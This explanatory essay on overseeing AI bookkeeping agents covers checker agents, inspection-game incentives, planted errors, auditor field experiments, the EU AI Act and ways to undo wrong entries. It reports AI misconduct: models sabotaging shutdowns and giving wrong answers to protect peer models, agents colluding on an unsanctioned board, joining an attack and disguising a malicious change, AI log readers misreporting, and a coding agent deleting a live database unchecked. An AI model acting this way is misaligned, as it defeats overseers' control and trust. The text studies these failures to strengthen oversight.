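A checking agent also has to report the mistakes it recognises. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by researchers in California, tested whether a model would disobey its user to protect another model. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario from the study, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would delete another model. The researchers told the tested model about its past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect that model.

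All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected other models. Their methods included deliberately giving wrong answers and interfering with shutdowns. They protected cooperative models more often, but also protected models they recognised as uncooperative. The rate of protective behaviour reached 99% in the most extreme case.

A validator in an accounts department may not behave like this. The 99% is a maximum, not an average. The company was fictional, the threat was deletion, and the models may have recognised a test or followed a familiar science-fiction plot. A validator that disputes which account a laptop was charged to does not threaten another model's existence. The study also measured protection from shutdown, not whether a checker reports a wrong entry. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution, which is not to tell the checking agent which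 agent made an entry or how the two have worked together before.

An unstaged incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

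None of the agents alerted a person. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, although many agents had noted that the activity was outside their task. In those cases, the agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, saw no easy way to reach a person, or raised the matter on the board instead. Agents occasionally restrained themselves or one another. One declined to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

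OpenAI had not assigned these agents to watch one another, so the incident does not show how often a dedicated monitor would report a problem. About 95% of them ran on the same research model, and other models might have behaved differently. But a firm should not expect its bookkeeping agents to report one another unprompted. A monitoring agent needs explicit instructions to report problems and a direct way to contact a person.

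### How AI log readers performed

The investigators also had to rely on AI agents. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand transcripts, most extremely long. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. METR says an investigation like this would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents.

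Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another AI reader review the case, which made the assessment worse. The second reader suggested that the original summary might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

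METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It found no specific case of an AI reader lying but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, so it was reviewing transcripts from copies of itself.

### When an agent checker is worth having

An agent checker can work quickly and read every entry before the entry takes effect. The software can start each check afresh, so the last entry of the day need not get less attention than the first. In Anthropic's approval study, the automatic classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. These advantages are large enough that a firm should usually add an agent checker to its existing controls.

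The arguments against having AI agents check one another are mainly reasons to keep the other controls. Agents can share a misunderstanding that affects thousands of entries, and text planted in an invoice can mislead every agent that reads it. People may also check less carefully when they know that someone or something else has already checked. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites research showing that double-checking can diffuse responsibility among nurses.

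Giving the validator different evidence probably matters at least as much as giving it a different model, though none of these studies compared the two. If both agents look up how the firm recorded its last laptop, they will both repeat any mistake in that record. The validator could instead use the firm's written rule and the purchase order. A monitoring agent also needs a log that the agents it watches cannot alter. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool results, though every case it found was a small test.

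An agent that checks a bookkeeping agent's entries should have its own login and separate authority. It should be able to hold an entry or alert the accountant, but not change the ledger, since its corrections would need checking too. The bookkeeping agent should not be able to dismiss the checking agent's alerts or change its instructions.

People still need to test the checking agents, and an ordinary random sample is a weak test. Suppose 20 of a month's 4,000 entries are wrong and two checking agents together miss 5.5% of those errors. On average, about one wrong entry remains among the roughly 3,860 they pass. If there is exactly one, a random sample of 300 passed entries has only about an 8% chance of including it.

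The accountant can learn more by testing both agents on copies of known past errors. If each agent misses 10 out of 100 and both miss the same 6, the correlation between their misses is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56. This estimate is rough, but it is based on the firm's own errors. The test errors should come from bank reconciliations, customers' complaints and the accountant's own samples, because errors that the checking agents found themselves would make them look better than they are.

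## What gives overseers a reason to look

Testing the checking agents on old errors might take the firm's accountant an afternoon, and nobody will soon notice if the accountant skips it. Whether someone makes a check depends partly on how much effort it takes and what they gain from it, and its value to them can differ greatly from its value to the firm.

### When a check pays for the overseer

Suppose checking one entry costs the overseer *c*, with time and effort counted in dollars. If the entry is wrong, the overseer finds the error with probability *s* and gains *B* from finding it. The gain may be a bonus, a manager's thanks or a penalty avoided. For example, if one missed error in five surfaces later and each of those costs the overseer 500 dollars in pay or reputation, finding an error saves 100 dollars on average. If a share *q* of the entries are wrong, a check pays for the overseer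 only when

*q* × *s* × *B* > *c*

With *c* = 2, *s* = 0.6 and *B* = 100, checking is no longer worthwhile when *q* falls below 2 / (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3%.

Suppose 1% of entries are wrong and each missed error costs the firm 1,000 dollars. A check then saves the firm 6 dollars on average and costs the overseer 2 dollars' worth of effort, so the firm would like the overseer to check every entry. But the overseer earns only 60 cents per check, and so skips it. Checking 4,000 entries would take 8,000 dollars' worth of effort and earn the overseer 2,400 dollars, while saving the firm 24,000 dollars.

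The overseer stops checking altogether when the agent's error rate falls below 3.3%, so a slightly more accurate agent can leave more errors in the ledger. If 3.5% of 4,000 entries are wrong, the overseer checks them all, finds 84 of the 140 errors and leaves 56. If the rate falls to 3%, the overseer doesn't check and all 120 errors remain. The ledger ends up with fewer errors than it had at 3.5% only once the agent's error rate drops below 1.4%. Training the overseer to pay attention will not solve this, because not checking is a sensible decision about how to spend the time.

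The firm can make checks easier, for instance by showing the invoice beside the entry, or it can raise the reward, *B*. At an error rate of 1%, *B* would have to exceed 333 dollars to give the reviewer a reason to check. A cash bonus that large could lead a reviewer to report debatable entries as errors, or to delay reporting a fault in the agent that keeps producing errors.

The number of errors a reviewer reports is also poor evidence of the reviewer's effort. A reviewer who reports 12 errors might have read the whole ledger and caught 12 of its 20 errors, or might have read only a tenth of a ledger with 200. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. When several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get the monitor to exert only the lowest.

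Most overseers also want to do their job well, which adds to *B* at no cost to the firm. The invented figures therefore illustrate how the pressures work but can't be used to estimate how often real accountants skip checks.

### When the operator chooses how careful to be

So far we have assumed a fixed error rate. The operator, the company or department that runs the AI agent, responds to fines, though the agent itself does not. The operator decides whether to test an update before using it and whether to use a cheaper model, and it may take more care when it expects the overseer to look.

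Suppose an outside provider runs the bookkeeping agent and saves 3 dollars on each entry it handles carelessly. To keep the arithmetic simple, every careless entry is wrong and every careful one is right. The provider pays a penalty of 30 dollars for each careless entry the overseer catches. The overseer's figures are the same as before.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
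| Provider is careless | Provider −15, overseer +58 | Provider +3, overseer 0 |
| Provider is careful | Provider 0, overseer −2 | Provider 0, overseer 0 |

The −15 is the $3 saved minus a 60% chance of paying $30, and the 58 is a 60% chance of earning $100 minus the $2 of effort.

If the provider were always careful, the overseer would stop checking. The provider would then become careless, the overseer would start checking again, and the provider would go back to being careful. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both sides therefore vary their choices at random.

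Let *x* be the share of entries that the provider handles carelessly and *y* the share that the overseer checks. A check gains the overseer 58*x* − 2(1 − *x*) on average. In equilibrium this must be zero, because otherwise the overseer would check everything or nothing, so *x* = 2/60, or 3.3%. Carelessness gains the provider 3(1 − *y*) − 15*y*, which is zero when *y* = 3/18, or 16.7%. With *g* for the provider's saving and *p* for the penalty, the general result is

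*x* = *c* / (*sB*) and *y* = *g* / (*sp*)

The penalty appears only in the formula for how often the overseer checks. If the firm doubles it to 60 dollars, the overseer checks 8.3% of entries instead of 16.7%, and the provider is careless just as often as before. About 133 of 4,000 entries are wrong in both cases, but the overseer finds only 7 of them instead of 13.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive this result for inspectors who never miss a violation. They credit the game to Tsebelis, who used speeding as an example. A driver who considers only the chance that police are watching overlooks that the police also respond to how many people speed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds the chance that an inspection misses the violation, which corresponds to *s* here.

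The equilibrium rate of carelessness is 3.3%, the same rate below which checking wasn't worthwhile in the first model. If carelessness is rarer than that, the overseer stops checking, and the provider notices and becomes more careless. To reduce carelessness, the firm therefore has to change the overseer's incentives. Halving the cost of a check or doubling the overseer's reward cuts carelessness to 1.7%.

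The argument assumes that the penalty and reward are large enough that a careless provider loses when the overseer checks and the overseer gains from catching it. It also assumes that both sides know each other's costs and adjust to them precisely, and that neither can commit itself in advance. A firm may be able to change that last condition. If it announces that software will pick 20% of entries at random and that the overseer must check them, carelessness costs the provider an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = 3.60 dollars an entry and saves only 3, so the provider is always careful. A heavier penalty now helps too, since doubling it would let the firm check 10% instead. But if the provider is always careful, the overseer has nothing to find and may only pretend to check.

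### What people do in inspection experiments

People in laboratory experiments only partly follow the theory. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people in Leipzig played a game for money. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points for each theft. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect someone, and earned 10 if that person had stolen. A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other.

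In theory, the thieves should have stolen half the time under both penalties, and inspections should have fallen from 83% under the lighter penalty to 20% under the heavier one. Inspections fell less than predicted, and theft fell by more than inspections did. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people do not fully work out their opponents' strategies. The 15 rounds at each penalty may also have been too few for the players' behavior to stabilize. Rauhut (2009) found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in such games.

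*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested rewards for inspectors in an experiment with 200 people. Stronger rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspection, which the theory does not predict. The experimental evidence therefore matches the theory on whether rewarding inspectors reduces violations, but not on the effect of penalties. A firm that can make only one change should probably improve the overseer's incentives rather than raise the provider's fine.

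Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. High penalties suppressed crime, except when inspectors were extremely scarce. Penalties then made no difference, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime began below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, all the simulated citizens became criminals, presumably because the inspectors stopped inspecting before crime became common enough for them to resume. No real population behaves this mechanically, but many firms start under similar conditions, with a single accountant and an agent whose errors are rare at first.

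### Rahman's answer to who monitors the monitor

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman addresses the problem of the overseer who only pretends to check. He proposes a contract that rewards a monitor for accuracy even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see the result. His 2010 working paper introduces the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night.

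Suppose Ann hires Bob to check the money in a till against the sales record. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count it. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch he reports, or pays for a clean report, he can earn the money without counting. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he reports none. Without counting, Bob can't know which report will earn him his wage.

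The payments have to grow as the tests become rarer. Suppose Ann takes money on one night in 20, and Bob needs a payment of 1 to make up for the effort of counting. In Rahman's version for a worker and a supervisor, the payment for a correct report would be 20 on those nights and about 1.05 on the others. Bob would earn an average of 1 if he always reported a mismatch or always reported none. If he counts, he earns an average of 2, or 1 after subtracting his effort, so he is just willing to count, and slightly higher pay would make counting his best option. With one test in 1,000 nights, the payment for catching it would be 1,000.

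Versions of this contract are common. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on scanner screens to see whether inspectors notice, and shops hire mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

Under the simple form of the contract, Bob would lose his wage on a night when a waiter really stole from the till, because Ann had taken nothing. Rahman's model avoids this by making the workers honest once Bob monitors them. A ledger contains real errors as well as tests, so a firm should never penalise a reviewer for reporting an error that turns out not to be a test.

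The contract also fails if the person who knows about the test tells the monitor. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and each monitor the next. It shows that monitoring is impossible if any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal and rewards are limited. Most accountants have some ethical motives, but whoever plants test errors in a firm's ledger still should not be a friend of the person looking for them.

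### Unpaid checking on blockchains

Blockchains are a test of what happens when people are supposed to check one another's entries without pay. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum until 2022, computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions. The winner earned a reward, and the other miners were expected to verify the block for nothing. Verifying took time they could have spent competing for the next block, a problem that Luu and others named the verifier's dilemma in 2015.

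Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, calculated how much a miner could gain by not verifying other miners' blocks. In their example, ten equally powerful miners each earn 10% of the rewards, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and verifying one takes 3.18 seconds. A single miner that stops verifying raises its share to 12.2%. However, if it builds on an invalid block, the others reject its work and it earns nothing. That risk is small when nearly all blocks are valid, just as an accountant who skips checks on a reliable agent is rarely caught.

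Alharby and colleagues considered the gain from skipping verification small on Ethereum at the time but expected it to grow with larger blocks. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the verifier's dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin chain on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a system in which people pay strangers to run computations and other strangers check the answers. They reasoned that paying for each check would attract checkers who did not really check, and that a bounty for each error found would work only if checkers expected errors to exist. TrueBit therefore offers a bounty and forces solvers to submit a wrong answer, on average, once in every thousand tasks. The solver prepares both a right and a wrong answer, then learns which one to submit. A checker who reports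 a forced error wins a jackpot.

TrueBit pays a jackpot to checkers who catch forced errors, and the jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If each check costs 2 dollars and one task in 1,000 contains a forced error, the jackpot has to be at least 2,000 dollars. A prize that large attracts cheats, since a solver could tip off an accomplice, or submit a wrong answer on purpose and then report it under another name. TrueBit therefore requires participants to put down deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Its designers estimated that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself for verification.

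Much of that expense comes from dealing with anonymous strangers. A firm knows its reviewers, pays them a salary and can dismiss them, so it should need much smaller prizes. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes doing without forced errors and jackpots. Several solvers each have to submit their own answer, and a dispute begins if the answers differ. A firm could similarly have two reviewers check the same invoice independently. Neither could simply click "approve", but the firm would pay for the work twice.

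### How many errors to plant

A planted error is a mistake that someone inserts on purpose to test whether overseers are looking. In the first model, 1% of entries are wrong, and checking is worthwhile only when more than 3.3% are. Planting errors in about another 2.3% of entries therefore makes checking worthwhile again. Out of 4,000 entries, that is 93 planted errors on top of 40 real ones. The overseer must know roughly how common planted errors are, because a secret test measures the overseer's behaviour without giving them a reason to change it.

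This calculation assumes that finding a planted error earns the same 100 dollars as finding a real one. If the reward is higher, the firm can plant fewer errors.

| Planted errors among 4,000 entries | Share of entries | Smallest reward that makes checking pay (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 2,333 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 467 |
| 40 | 1% | 233 |
| 93 | 2.3% | 100 |

An overseer who finds 60% of the planted errors earns about 5,600 dollars a month from them in every row. The firm avoids 24,000 dollars in losses from real errors, so the scheme is worth its cost in this example. Planting fewer errors leaves less to clean up, but it makes the overseer's pay depend more on luck and increases the temptation to find out where they were planted.

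Planted errors also give the firm its only direct measure of *s*, because the firm knows how many it planted. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval study served the same purpose. Planted errors can also help a reviewer find real ones by making errors less rare and providing feedback.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in AI agents' output to give overseers a reason to look. If an overseer misses one, the organisation can give that person a break, other work or more training. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. They base the proposal on earlier research on automation and do not test it on working overseers.

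Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve oversight. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If every planted error is a swapped digit, reviewers will get good at spotting those and may miss the laptop recorded under office supplies. The firm should model its planted errors on mistakes the agent has made and change them regularly.

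### The cost of planting errors in a live record

An overseer who finds 60% of errors would miss 37 of 93 planted errors and 16 of 40 real ones. Unless someone removed the remaining planted errors, the ledger would end up with 53 errors, more than the 40 it would have had if nobody had checked it. If the person who kept the list of planted errors lost it, any still in the ledger would become ordinary errors.

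Readers may also act on a planted error before anyone removes it. A firm that plants a wrong bank account number could pay a stranger, and a bookkeeping agent that looks up earlier entries could copy a planted mistake into new ones. A wrong dose planted in a patient's file could kill the patient. Planting false entries may also be illegal in accounts that a firm must keep for the tax office. Staff who know about the tests may assume that a real error is planted and leave it for someone else to remove.

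Most of these problems disappear if the planted error never enters the record. Where an agent's changes need approval, the firm can put false proposals in the queue. If the reviewer approves one, the software discards it and logs the miss. Where changes are audited afterwards, the accountant's assistant can add false entries to the sample the accountant reads, without changing the ledger. A hospital can do the same with drafts for invented patients, though doctors who don't remember the patient will recognise the test.

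Planting errors to score overseers does not suit those who watch a live record that the public reads, such as Wikipedia volunteers with watchlists. The errors would mislead readers, and scoring the overseers would not justify that.

### Auditors in Gujarat who had a reason to tell the truth

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much overseers' behaviour can change when their incentives do. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

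In the changed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. Engineers from independent colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

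Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard, and many of these fell just below the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old one, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

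Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks would do little if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and a higher fee without back-checks might only make lying more profitable. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

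A provider that runs a bookkeeping agent and chooses and pays the person who checks it has the same conflict of interest as the old factories. So does a department whose manager gets credit for the agent's output and decides whether the reviewer keeps the job. The firm can have someone outside that department choose and pay the reviewer, and announce what share of the reviewer's checks it will repeat.

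Back-checks need no false data, which makes them attractive for a live record, but they work best when errors are common. Suppose a reviewer has to read 600 entries, of which 0.5% are wrong, and instead approves them all unread. If a second person repeats 20% of the checks, there is a 55% chance that those 120 entries contain no errors, in which case the reviewer will look diligent. Twenty planted errors would expose the same reviewer at once. The back-checkers in Gujarat had much more to find than they would in a good agent's ledger, because the air there was polluted.

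### Does accountability make people check?

People may also check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their flight simulator study. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automatic aid had failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice less often.

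In an earlier study of professional pilots, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, telling the pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. This mixed evidence is consistent with Preston and colleagues' warning that accountability alone is unlikely to prevent automation bias.

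An overseer's reason to look also depends on what they are accountable for. In the model, an accountant who has to explain each error that surfaces has a larger *B*, while one who has to explain why only 150 entries got done this morning has a larger *c*. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets for output volume and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

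### The AI Act's rules on overseers

The EU AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties for high-risk systems, though the duties won't apply to most of these systems until December 2027. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, reverse or stop what it does. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

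Understandable output makes an entry easier to check, competence and training raise the chance that the check finds the error, and authority lets the overseer act on it. But neither article gives the overseer a reason to check or specifies how much time to spend on each entry. A regulator could read "necessary support" as including enough time, but a firm could just as easily meet the requirement with a training course and a line in a job description. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

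### Blame without control

A named overseer who lacks time and power may serve mainly as someone to blame, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the operators took much of the blame although the information they had in the control room was misleading.

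A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note after a long clinic can be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching, and so can an accountant who has 20 hours a month to check 4,000 entries. If a wrong entry causes a loss, the audit trail will show that the accountant was responsible, but not that reading every entry would have taken 133 hours. Blaming the accountant doesn't improve oversight, because someone who can't prevent most errors has little reason to try harder, and the managers who could provide more time have no reason to do so.

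The reply to Elish's argument is that leaving the overseer unnamed would be worse. If nobody in particular has to answer for the ledger, each person can assume that someone else is checking it, as some nurses do when two of them share a check. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study also did better when they were held accountable. Elish's argument is therefore a reason to match overseers' responsibility to their control rather than remove it.

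In the example, the accountant can read 600 entries in 20 hours, and can fairly be held responsible for choosing those entries sensibly and checking them carefully. The manager who set the hours should be held responsible for the risk in the other 3,400. The accountant also needs the power to stop the agent without first asking the person whose targets depend on it.

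## Undoing a wrong entry and its consequences

An accountant who can stop the agent can prevent further errors, but someone still has to correct the wrong entries it has already made. If nobody has used a wrong entry yet, changing it back is enough. A few weeks later, other people may have added valid work that depends on it, and money may have left the bank.

### How one invoice becomes two

Suppose the bookkeeping agent posts a repair company's invoice for $500 on 3 September. The accounting software saves the entry, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent assumes the attempt failed and posts the invoice again. The invoice has no number, so the database rule against repeated invoice numbers doesn't stop the second entry.

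*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with a lost confirmation. Agents that simply tried again produced a duplicate in 53% of 960 trials with two small open models, and in 58% of 960 trials with two commercial models. In the five of 12 tasks where nothing blocked a repeated request, the small models' retries produced a duplicate every time. When the researchers made every service recognise repeated requests, the commercial models produced no duplicates. Those models also recovered from the lost confirmation in 97% of the cases where they could do the task without that fault, compared with 33% when only some services recognised repeats.

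Services usually recognise a repeat by an idempotency key, an identifier that tells the software to carry out a request only once. In these tests, identical requests within a task had the same key, so the software could have merged two genuine bills for 500 dollars. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model writes its request afresh each time, so a retry may differ from the original, no longer match its key and be treated as new. A firm can avoid both problems by using the supplier's invoice number as the key. If there is no number, the agent should search the ledger for the invoice before trying again.

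In the example, nobody notices the duplicate. The firm pays the repair company 1,000 dollars on 10 September, and on 15 October it files a tax report that counts 1,000 dollars of repairs. On 20 October the repair company's statement shows that the company owes the firm 500 dollars, and the accountant finds the second entry. By then, staff and agents have made more than 6,000 other entries.

### Four ways to correct the record

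| Method | Effect on the duplicate invoice | Effect on the later entries | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the snapshot of 2 September | Removes it, along with the original | Erases them | Widespread damage, found before others have added much |
| Restoring one entry to its earlier state | Removes it | Keeps them | A wrong address or draft that nobody has relied on |
| Cancelling a delayed deletion | None, because nobody deleted anything | Keeps them | A deletion noticed during the waiting period |
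| Compensating entry | Leaves it visible but cancels its effect | Keeps them | Ledgers, and entries that others have relied on |

A snapshot is a stored copy of the whole record at one moment. Restoring the ledger from the 2 September snapshot would erase six weeks of other people's work, and the bank would still have paid the 1,000 dollars. The accountant can often make better use of a snapshot by copying only the missing or damaged entries from it.

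Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's change to a file after someone else has edited it. In four test files, a second writer edited a different paragraph from the agent. Restoring the original file erased the second writer's work every time. A guarded undo, which goes ahead only if nobody has touched the file since the agent did, left all four files unchanged for a person to resolve. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also left the decision to a person.

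The same precaution works for a single database entry. If the agent moved the laptop from equipment to office supplies, the undo command should be "change the account back to equipment if it is still office supplies". In the researchers' tests, such a command worked when someone had since changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row. Without such a condition, an undo command can reverse the wrong person's work. The researchers used a command that undoes the latest saved change in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. A colleague had saved a change after the agent, so the command removed the colleague's change from the current version history and left the agent's in place.

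These were small, deliberately chosen cases with one change at a time. They show that a careless undo can destroy valid work, but not how often it does or what happens when two people write at once.

### Why accountants add an entry instead of deleting one

In the example, the accountant posts a compensating entry for 500 dollars that refers to the duplicate. The table shows its effect in dollars.

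| Entry | Repair costs | Owed to the repair company | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invoice | +500 | +500 | 0 |
| Duplicate invoice | +500 | +500 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Balance before the correction | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating entry | −500 | −500 | 0 |
| Refund | 0 | +500 | +500 |
| Final balance | 500 | 0 | −500 |

Before the correction, the repair company's account stands at zero and looks settled. The compensating entry brings it to −500, which means the company owes the firm a refund. Anyone who saw 1,000 dollars of repairs in an earlier report can also see why the figure changed. If the accountant had deleted the duplicate, the ledger would no longer match the tax report, and a later reader might suspect that someone was hiding something.

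The correction doesn't fix the tax report. The firm reported 500 dollars too little profit for July to September, so at a tax rate of 20% it underpaid by 100 dollars. A compensating entry dated 20 October corrects the year's total but leaves the September quarter wrong, and the firm may have to file an amended report. If an agent proposes the compensating entry, a person should check that it cancels the duplicate only once and that the two invoices were for the same repair.

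### Transactions and sagas

Databases have a simpler remedy for errors they detect at once. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none does. Posting a repair invoice, for example, takes two changes, one to repair costs and one to the supplier's account. If the program crashes between them, the database discards the first. Other users normally can't see the changes until the transaction ends with a commit, so discarding them harms nobody.

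A database cannot cancel a transaction after committing it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that commits every database change before it replies to the agent, so when they sent the standard cancel command after the reply, there was nothing left to cancel.

One transaction could not cover the invoice, the payment a week later and the tax report in October. The database would have to lock the affected entries for six weeks, and the bank and the tax office would not be part of it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution for long jobs in 1987, which they called a saga. A saga splits the job into transactions *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, which commit one at a time, and pairs each step that may need undoing with a compensating transaction *C*. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

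*T*₁, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₁

In the example, *C*₁ is the compensating entry, *C*₂ is the refund and *C*₃ is the amended tax report. Compensation does not have to return the database to its earlier state. When an airline cancels a booking, it adds one seat to the current number of free seats rather than restoring the earlier number, because other passengers have booked since.

Sagas have two weaknesses. Other people can see and use each step's result before the job is finished, and a compensating step can fail, for instance if the repair company goes bankrupt before it pays the refund. A saga starts compensating when a step fails, so it would not do so in the example, where every step succeeded. The firm can still prepare the compensating steps in advance, but a person or a check has to notice the duplicate and start them. There is little evidence on how well agents carry out such steps.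 Sah and colleagues left sagas out of their comparison because the simulated services had no compensating actions prepared.

### Letting an agent act first

If an action is easy to undo, a person can check its result afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed around this idea. It argues that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to read the code that would do it. The system offers an undo where possible and otherwise limits the damage, for example by giving the agent only the credentials its task requires.

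For databases, the system offers two kinds of undo. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command for each change, and the software can test the change and its reverse on a small artificial database. Other people can keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong. In the second, the software holds the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. This makes the undo reliable, but other users may have to wait. An accountant who reviews entries at the end of the month can't hold thousands of transactions open until then, so a shared ledger would need reverse commands or compensating entries.

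The paper describes a design and reports no test results. Patil and colleagues also accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

Newer systems try to delay effects that nobody can reverse. In *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026), the agent makes its changes in a separate copy, and its outgoing messages and requests are held in a queue. The software checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. In Chen and Dong's tests, this exposed rule violations spread over several steps that existing defences had missed. For the invoice, the software could compare both entries with the planned payment before any money left. However, if a person has to do the checking, the agent must again wait for approval.

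Wang, Wen and colleagues review several other recent systems. One, Planarian, saves the agent's local state and records a compensating action for each change the agent makes elsewhere. Its developers have tested it in experiments, but it works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed. None of the reviewed systems removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that shows the user which steps an undo would reverse and which it can't. For the duplicate invoice, the preview would mark the payment and the tax report as steps that can't be reversed.

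Rollback tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It is also unclear how much approval work these tools would save. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs under a rule that requires a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Adding automatic backups of private files would have prevented one request.

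### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, set out to delete a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk) that held the live database. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is used for testing, and had not checked.

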